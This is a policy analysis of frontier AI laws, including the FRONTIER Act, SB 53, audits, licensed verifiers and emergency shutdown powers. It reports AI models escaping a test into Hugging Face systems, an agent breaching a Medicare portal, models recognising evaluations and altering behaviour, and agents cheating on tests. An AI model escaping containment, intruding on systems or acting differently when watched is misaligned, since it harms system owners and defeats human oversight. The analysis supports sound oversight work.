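The FRONTIER Act classifies developers by both computing power and company size. A company becomes a frontier developer by training one model with more than 10^26 operations. To count as "large", it must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months, counting its affiliates. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office explains that each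 tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it.

Here are three invented companies, each of which has trained the trillion-parameter model from the example:

| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $30 billion | $45 billion | Very large |
| Birch | $400 million | $3 billion | Large |
| Cedar | $10 million | $6 billion | Frontier developer only |

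Alder has to do everything in the bill, including hiring an independent verification organisation. Birch needs a framework, a yearly audit and regular reports on internal use. It must also register with the government and, if it is privately held, name anyone who owns 5% or more of it. In California, Birch would not need a framework because its revenue is too low.

Cedar is a research laboratory that is funded by investors and sells almost nothing. It spends twice as much as Birch on the same kind of model but has far fewer duties. It needs no framework, and it has to publish a model report only when it releases a model to others. If Cedar keeps its best model for its own research, it may never have to publish anything, although it must still report incidents. Investors have put billions of dollars into real AI laboratories with no product, so Congress should consider dropping the revenue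 test or letting high spending alone put a company in the higher tiers.

Alder takes in about $27 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day under the American bill would cost it less than an hour's revenue. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of yearly turnover, would be about $300 million for Alder. A single violation of the American bill would have to last 300 days to reach that amount. The US attorney general could also ask a court to order Alder to comply, which may worry the company more than the fine.

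### Would these laws have revealed two incidents in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The timing helped the FRONTIER Act's sponsors. Representative Erin Houchin called that week's escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

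A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

California's SB 53 was in force during both incidents but probably did not require a report of either. It counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a computer intrusion usually causes neither. The law does cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt. That might apply to the Hugging Face case, depending on how the models got out and what the test was for. If so, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services.

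Neither New York's law nor Illinois's audit requirement had taken effect. Both states' provisions are very similar to California's, so they would probably lead to much the same result, except that New York would require the report within 72 hours.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report of both, because it drops the condition that someone be killed or injured. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary. But the bill never defines "loss of control". If a model left its test environment and engineers shut it down an hour later, the developer could argue that it never lost control. It could also argue that an agent that broke into a portal while doing a user's task was just doing the task badly. Defining the term as any action on outside systems that neither the developer nor the user authorised would settle both cases.

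In Europe, the Code of Practice gives signatories five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. This requirement probably covers both incidents if the breaches were serious enough, but an unreleased test model may fall outside the AI Act, which regulates models on the European market. Both incidents happened before August 2, 2026, and until that date the Commission could not fine anyone for failing to report.

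| Law | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Who would get the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not, unless the models deceived OpenAI | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, had it applied | Probably the same as California | Probably not | State regulators, 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, if the model was on the EU market | Probably, if serious enough | AI Office, 5 days |
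| FRONTIER Act, had it applied | Probably | Probably | Under Secretary, 72 hours |

None of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The FRONTIER Act would give copies of reports to state attorneys general who ask for them, but it has no similar provision for foreign governments, and even within the department only people who need to know would have access. Australia's own privacy law requires the organisation that holds people's data to notify them of a breach, but an organisation cannot report a breach it hasn't noticed. The simplest remedy is to require developers to promptly tell the owner of any system their models enter without permission, which would help the owner more than a confidential report to Washington.

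The deadlines also start only when the developer finds out, so a company with poor monitoring could learn of a breach three months late, report it the next day and still comply.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, concluded from the Hugging Face incident that reports after the fact do nothing to keep a model inside its test environment. He pushed for new language on containment and a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

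A proposal from November 2026 would have developers report near misses as well. If a model tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it, nobody may have lost control of anything, but other developers would want to know how it tried. Pilots in the United States have for decades been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which looks for patterns. But AI developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, so a careless definition of a near miss could produce thousands of reports a week and hide the few that matter. The rule should therefore cover only attempts that got past at least one safeguard and did not occur in a test designed to provoke them.

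### Can a company comply with an empty document?

The main objection to disclosure laws is that a company can obey them without disclosing much. Bullock gives the example of xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, often warns that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. Yet xAI complies with California's law by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones" framework, which describes its precautions in cursory and general terms. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors usually provide.

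The law even gives large developers a reason to be vague, because it penalises them for breaking their own frameworks. Suppose one company promises to "use appropriate tests for biological risk", and another promises to run three named tests and cancel a release if the model passes any of them. The second promise is far more useful to the public, but it is also the only one a prosecutor could easily show had been broken.

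Bullock proposes letting a regulator set minimum standards. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would require an annual review of them. For example, a rule could require a framework to name its tests, the results that would stop a release, and the person who makes the decision. xAI would then have to add the missing details to its framework.

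This is a good answer, but it has limits. Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as narrow. The earlier draft covered the "minimum quality" of both frameworks and model reports, but the bill as introduced expressly provides for minimum requirements only for frameworks. For model reports, it mentions only matters such as formats and procedures. Little would therefore stop companies in Cedar's position, which need no framework, from publishing thin reports.

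The quality of minimum standards also depends on the officials who write them. A Commerce Department that doubts the risks could approve something close to xAI's document, while a zealous one could make every company run tests that stopped being informative a year ago. The yearly review reduces that danger. A sensible rule would specify which questions companies have to answer in their frameworks and leave them some freedom in how to answer.

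Even a bare framework has some value, because California requires companies to publish theirs, and anyone can compare xAI's with its rivals' and see which company has written less. The comparison may embarrass a company or put off a careful customer, though it evidently hasn't persuaded xAI to write more.

### Protecting employees who speak up

A well-written framework may still be untrue, and employees are often the first to know. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These provisions don't protect an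 engineer who works on something else and discovers a problem, though California's general whistleblower law covers reports of illegal conduct.

Few rules govern AI, so it matters a great deal whether whistleblower protections cover conduct that is dangerous but legal. Bullock criticised the Great American AI Act for protecting only people who reported a violation of federal law. He preferred Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate bill that also covers "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix the problem.

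Instead, the FRONTIER Act left out whistleblower protection. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, rates the draft's whistleblower provisions more highly than Bullock does. It considers them the best-thought-out part of the draft because they covered the whole industry and employees could not sign them away. The omission is especially odd because the bill creates a confidential channel through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. An engineer at Cedar could use it to report that a model had escaped, but the bill would not stop Cedar from firing her.

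## Who should check developers' safety claims?

Regulators can't count on an employee coming forward whenever a safety framework is untrue, so most serious proposals also include outside checks. In a compliance audit, outside reviewers check whether a developer followed its own framework. In an adequacy assessment, they judge whether the framework and the precautions behind it are good enough. In direct testing, a government body examines the model itself.

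Suppose Alder, the largest of the three invented companies, promises that before it releases a model, it will run three tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons. A compliance auditor would look for records showing that Alder ran them. A company with a vague framework should pass this kind of audit easily. An assessor would ask whether a model could pass all three tests and still help someone make a pathogen. A government tester would question the model directly, perhaps using secret knowledge about weapons.

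### How the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require both compliance audits and adequacy assessments. Any competent outside firm could do the yearly audit, but only a federally licensed independent verification organisation (a "verifier") could do the assessment. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, likes this arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute.

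The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licences. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for judging developers' precautions and keeping its methods current. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Verifiers would therefore have good reason to document the problems they find.

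*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an online analysis, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary's post. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, but no deadline for licensing any. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first licence goes to an organisation with room for clients. A Commerce Department that disliked the scheme could therefore stall it by never granting a licence.

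The verifier could see unredacted records and systems and talk to staff. Its work would also cover models the developer uses only internally. The developer could impose narrow security rules, but the verifier would have to report any important limit on what it saw. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to get a damaging passage softened.

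The verifier judges whether precautions are enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent an expected $5 billion in losses a year, but the standard wouldn't require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A better standard would also require every precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

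The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes a different complaint, that the bill lets companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own models even though they have a strong incentive to release risky ones. This is partly unfair, because the verifier also weighs the risks and benefits independently. But the developer still decides when to release, and the bill doesn't require it to wait for the verifier's report.

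If a verifier determines that a model's precautions are so poor that a catastrophe is imminent, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can then consider an emergency order. The 72 hours begin only when the verifier makes its determination, so it could spend three weeks deciding and still meet the deadline. Congress could fix this by requiring an early warning as soon as the verifier has serious grounds for suspicion.

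### Illinois's narrower audit

Illinois has already enacted a law requiring compliance audits, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the act starts to take effect (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Skipping the audit can cost the developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

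The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate considered, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit provision is worded almost identically. A bill in the New York State Senate also addresses outside checks of whether developers follow their own frameworks.

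| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Main question | Did the developer obey the act, including its own framework? | Did it follow its own framework? | Are its precautions adequate? |
| Who does it | A competent third party | A competent third party | A federally licensed verifier |
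| How often | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Earliest start | January 2028 | One year after enactment | One year after the first suitable licence |

Bullock considers the Illinois provisions well designed but doubts they will work, because the state has little capacity to run a complex programme for out-of-state technology companies. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few standards for auditing frontier AI are generally accepted yet. He expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

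### What happens when a company pays its own auditor

A developer will probably rehire an auditor that finds no problems and may drop one that finds fault. Even without bribes, lenient firms get more of the work over time.

Credit ratings offer a test of whether assessors are more lenient when the companies they assess pay them. Until 1974, the rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings, while its rival Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's was stricter than Moody's while investors paid it. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's, and the increase was concentrated among bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest.

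The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had long hired their own environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

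This is unusually strong evidence that the payment system matters, although the experiment can't show which of the changes helped most. AI is also harder to audit than a chimney, because a second inspector can put another probe in the chimney, but two honest experts may disagree about whether Alder's precautions are adequate.

The problem could be worse for AI in one respect, because verifiers would have so few customers. A verifier with two clients of equal size puts half its income at risk if it annoys one. But even a client that provides a tiny share of a verifier's income can have too much influence. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, and still approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Enron was far more important to the Houston partners who handled its account than to the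 firm as a whole.

Stout (2026) argues against verifiers in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, citing the rating agencies. He adds that verifiers don't remove the need for a regulator, because they need licences, access to company systems and a state that can enforce their decisions. In his view, this merely reorganises state oversight around new intermediaries. He prefers monitoring who gets access to the most dangerous capabilities and writing clear rules against particular kinds of misuse.

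Stout is right that a system of verifiers needs a capable state. But supervising a handful of verifiers takes fewer specialists than inspecting every developer directly, and verifiers can pay higher salaries than a government department can. His alternative also leaves out many of the risks. For example, checking customers' identities does nothing about an AI model that escapes from its developer's own computers. The objection that verifiers only look independent is harder to answer, because their independence depends on the rules for who chooses and pays them.

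### Making verifiers more independent

The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules and require verifiers to report their sources of income. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verification model, says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI laboratories. That makes it a more credible advocate, but verifiers would presumably get most of their income from the companies they assess, and the bill lets each developer choose its own verifier.

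It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for the government to assign the verifiers, as in Gujarat. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar plan for credit ratings on complex securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and regulators never adopted the plan. Developers would reasonably object to showing their most valuable secrets to an organisation they hadn't chosen. An administration could also send a hostile verifier to a company it disliked. Choosing at random from the qualified verifiers would prevent this, and each developer could be allowed to reject one verifier for a stated conflict of interest.

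Guaranteed access matters just as much, because even an honest verifier can't assess what it isn't allowed to see. The bill would fine a very large developer for each day it refused access. It would also let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier one, similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Ordering these at random would do much more to keep verifiers honest than ordering them only after an accident, because verifiers would know that someone might repeat their work.

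The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report each year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* takes this as a sign that Congress remembers the lessons of finance, but the report would apply only part of them. Verifiers also need inspections of their individual work, like those Congress introduced for auditors after Enron. It created a board that inspects individual company audits and publishes results for each audit firm. In 2023, the board's inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. The inspectors often choose risky audits, so the figure doesn't represent all audits, but a general report on the market would not have uncovered the problem.

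Immunity is the weakest part of the scheme. Bullock thinks that in Illinois only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit would discourage developers from hiring a rubber-stamp auditor. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe. A suit could succeed only if someone died or was seriously injured and the plaintiff proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. There is a case for some protection, since no small organisation could survive a billion-dollar claim for an honest mistake. But with this much immunity, deterring careless verification would depend almost entirely on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences, and revoking one would be awkward if the country had only two or three verifiers.

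### What should happen after a bad assessment?

Bullock found a serious gap in the Great American AI Act, the earlier draft. The government could fine a developer for failing to hire an auditor or refusing access to records, but it was unclear whether anything had to happen if the auditor found the developer's precautions inadequate.

The July bill narrowed the gap but did not close it. Suppose a verifier tells Alder on March 1 that its biological safeguards are too weak and recommends better filters. Alder has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and it writes that it intends to study the matter. The verifier has a week to give its opinion and calls this response inadequate. By March 31, Alder sends the opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted copy of the original report. Alder has met every deadline without changing its filters.

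The bill gives nobody clear power to make Alder install the filters unless the danger is imminent. It tells the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might be enough. But in discussing the earlier draft, Bullock warned that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into general wording.

Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow. The revision would address Bullock's objection through corrective orders, which would require a developer to fix a failing, not just reply to a report about it.

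A good corrective order would name the failing, set a deadline and let the developer propose another way to achieve the same reduction in risk. It is harder to say who should have the final say when Alder and its verifier disagree. If the verifier's recommendations were automatically binding, a private body with almost complete legal immunity could dictate how a huge company builds its products. An official should therefore decide, giving written reasons and allowing a quick appeal. Corrective orders would also make the payment problem worse. Alder can tolerate a strict report that causes some embarrassment, but one that leads to a six-month engineering project gives it a strong reason to look for a more lenient verifier. Congress should therefore change how verifiers are chosen when it gives their findings more force.

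The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes first. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), so Trahan will have a friendlier House if she has to reintroduce it.

### What the American and British testing institutes can do

Governments can also test models themselves, and the United States and Britain have had institutes for this since 2023. The American one was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". The institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

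NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a centre that makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of dangerous abilities, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The centre also examines foreign models, and in 2026 it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found that the company's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

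The centre's resources are small for this job. Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, a tenth of the yearly sum in Obernolte and Trahan's first draft. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how recent changes in staff and leadership have affected the centre's capacity and independence. The centre's mission is also awkward, because it is supposed to find faults in American models, resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of them and secure American dominance of international standards. Some of the most sensitive testing may happen elsewhere, since a 2026 executive order called for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release.

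Britain's AI Security Institute is much better funded, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models. The institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but doing so was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get around the protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Developers can use results like these, which a compliance audit would not produce, to fix weaknesses before release.

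Neither institute can make a developer hand over a model. Companies cooperate partly because the testers are useful to them and partly to stay on good terms with governments, and either reason could disappear just when a test result threatened to delay an important release. A legal right of access would solve this. It would not have to include the power to block releases, which is a much bigger step.

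### Why a good test result can mislead

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than it can prove the model lacks one. Testers may miss an ability because they didn't find the right instructions or give the model the right tools, and a more patient user may find it after release.

Rare failures are also hard to find. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each try, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives a useful rule of thumb:

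highest failure rate consistent with a clean result ≈ 3 ÷ number of tries

After 1,000 tests without a failure, a model's true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a model that handles a million similar requests a day would fail 3,000 times a day. Testers would need about three million tests without a failure to show that the rate was below one in a million. These calculations assume the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

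That assumption is increasingly doubtful. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The models dated from early 2025, and today's are probably better at this.

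A model's ability to recognise a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking, such as hiding information from its users. The rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and the researchers found that this reasoning made misbehaviour less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

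Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. An agent with internet access may find the published answer to a hacking exercise instead of working it out, and the testers then credit it with a skill it may not have. The American centre has published research on this kind of cheating.

Testers can make their exercises more realistic, but each new generation of models may still recognize them as tests. So verifiers should also study what models do in real work, for example by searching the records of a company's internal agents for attempts to avoid monitoring. The FRONTIER Act's access rules would let them do this at a very large developer. A government institute that receives only a finished model for a few weeks of voluntary testing would not see those records.

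## Should a government be able to block or shut down a model?

Neither the American nor the British testing institute can stop a release, whatever its tests find. A licensing law would require approval before release or, in stricter versions, before training, while an emergency power would let the government restrict a model that already exists. Licensing delays every model it covers, including harmless ones, and requires the developer to justify approval. An emergency order affects only the model it names, and the government has to justify it, but the order may come too late to prevent harm.

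### The case for approval before release

The classic argument for licensing comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper identified three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. Each is a reason to check a model before release. The paper suggested licences as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside a regulator with the power to punish violations. It also warned about overregulation and acknowledged that its definition of a frontier model was too vague for a statute.

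Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have abilities that severely threatened public safety. It is no longer safe to assume this about newer models, because Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in 2026.

Supporters of licensing often point to medicines and aircraft. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how American regulators approve both. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then separately approves its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug through laboratory research, human trials, review and monitoring after sale. In both industries the maker knows far more about the product than the public does, and a mistake can kill people.

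The comparison is weaker for the tests themselves. A drug has a fixed composition and a stated use, so a trial can measure whether patients with a particular disease get better. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and its users can give it new tools or retrain it after approval. Aircraft inspectors can draw on well-understood physics and decades of accident reports. A model, unlike a wing, may behave differently because someone is testing it.

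AI models also differ from drugs in how quickly they are replaced. The FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug application in about ten months. On June 12, 2026, OpenAI's flagship was GPT-5.5, and two weeks later the company was previewing GPT-5.6. A regulator that took ten months to review a model would often approve it after its developer had replaced it.

Nuclear power is a better comparison than drugs for the danger a model poses before release, since a model can break into other companies' computers at that stage and a drug in a warehouse harms nobody. Mark and Scher note that a reactor needs a permit for construction and a licence for operation, and that it must include features to prevent accidents. Under an equivalent rule for AI, officials would check the developer's security before training began. The rule would also give them much more control over research.

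### What happened in the United States in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity, less than two weeks after declining to sign a very similar one. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change was to cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with "trusted partners", whom they and officials choose together. The order states that these provisions do not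 authorise mandatory licensing. It also sets no deadline for releasing the model to the general public, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

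The two sides disagreed about the danger, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic had then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found only a handful of minor software flaws, that the government already knew about them, and that other public models could find them too.

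The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter applied to all foreigners but relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as Russia and China. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23.

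The government then loosened the restrictions in stages. In late June it cleared Mythos for about 100 American companies, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. Both models returned 19 days after the letter, on July 1. The law firm Steptoe reports that Fable came back with a new safety filter, which the Commerce Department's AI laboratory had tested.

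OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. Steptoe notes that the list was secret and that nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said this arrangement should not become the long-term default. On July 8, 12 days after the limited release began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

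The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or who had seen it. In November, The Information reported that officials were still withholding it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

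### Licensing without published rules

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the White House denies running a licensing system, with an official telling CNBC that it doesn't approve private companies' releases. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 launch. OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's best models offline, so it had good reason to treat a government request as an order.

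Critics who rarely agree on regulation have objected to the Trump administration's de facto licensing of AI models. Dean Ball, who once worked on AI policy for Trump, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The centre-left Center for American Progress makes the same complaint in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and adds that Congress never authorised the system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and after customers had started using the model.

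The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set clear requirements for frontier models and create a limited power to restrict them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, argued in May that voluntary testing through existing channels would be enough and that any point where regulators could block a model would become a political tool.

The government can reasonably defend its action on some points. If Sacks's account is right, officials knew that a widely available model could help with serious attacks, that its developer wouldn't act, and that no statute covered the problem. Waiting for Congress would have left the model online for months. The ban was not permanent, and the episode ended with a filter that the government's own experts had tested. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's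 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called for a government power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous.

But Amodei also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the letter provided no protection against either. Rozenshtein says the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which weakens the safety explanation. Outsiders can't tell whether the order was prudent or excessive without the evidence behind it. A fair process would have required officials to give that evidence to Anthropic and, if necessary, to a judge.

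### What the proposed laws would allow

The FRONTIER Act, which would also create licensed verifiers, has the most detailed process. The version before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could restrict the model's development and internal use as well as its release. The order would have to describe the danger and how the developer could get the restrictions lifted.

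Suppose that on March 1 the Secretary orders Alder, the largest of the three invented companies, to suspend a model. Alder would normally have had notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. This provisional order lasts at most 45 days, until April 15. Alder has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The government must show Alder the information it relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. However, the Secretary or someone who works for the Secretary hears the case.

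If the Secretary issues a final order on April 15, it lasts 90 days, until July 14. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires new findings. Once the final order is issued, Alder can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. The judge may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so Alder would have a harder time winning than if the government had to prove the danger again.

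The bill bars courts from reviewing the provisional order until there is a final one, except on some constitutional claims. So if the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse on April 15, a court may never decide whether the danger was real. The withdrawal of Fable lasted 19 days and would have fallen well within the provisional period. A company should be able to get an emergency hearing before a judge within about a week, with the order in force while it waits.

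The bill would still be a large improvement on the situation in June 2026. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of each order within three days and publish final orders. The bill would also make this process the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But that clause covers only restrictions justified by such a risk, so officials who cited espionage or ordinary cybersecurity might still be able to use export controls. Congress could close the gap by extending the clause to any restriction on a model for safety or security reasons.

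The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal office that defends civilian networks. The rules could include gentler steps, such as slowing a model down or moving customers to an earlier version.

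After a serious incident, the Secretary could order a company to use these controls. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. It would get access to a judge much faster than under the FRONTIER Act, but the bill sets no expiry date for orders and doesn't require the government to renew its findings.

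Senate negotiators are considering a power closer to licensing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

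| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to act | Imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident has occurred | A model is unsafe to release |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Not yet public |
| Length of an order | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | No limit | Not yet public |
| Court review | After a final order | From the start | Yes, details unknown |
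| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Up to $20 million a day | Not yet public |

These penalties are large enough to matter. A fine of $20 million a day would consume most of Alder's revenue.

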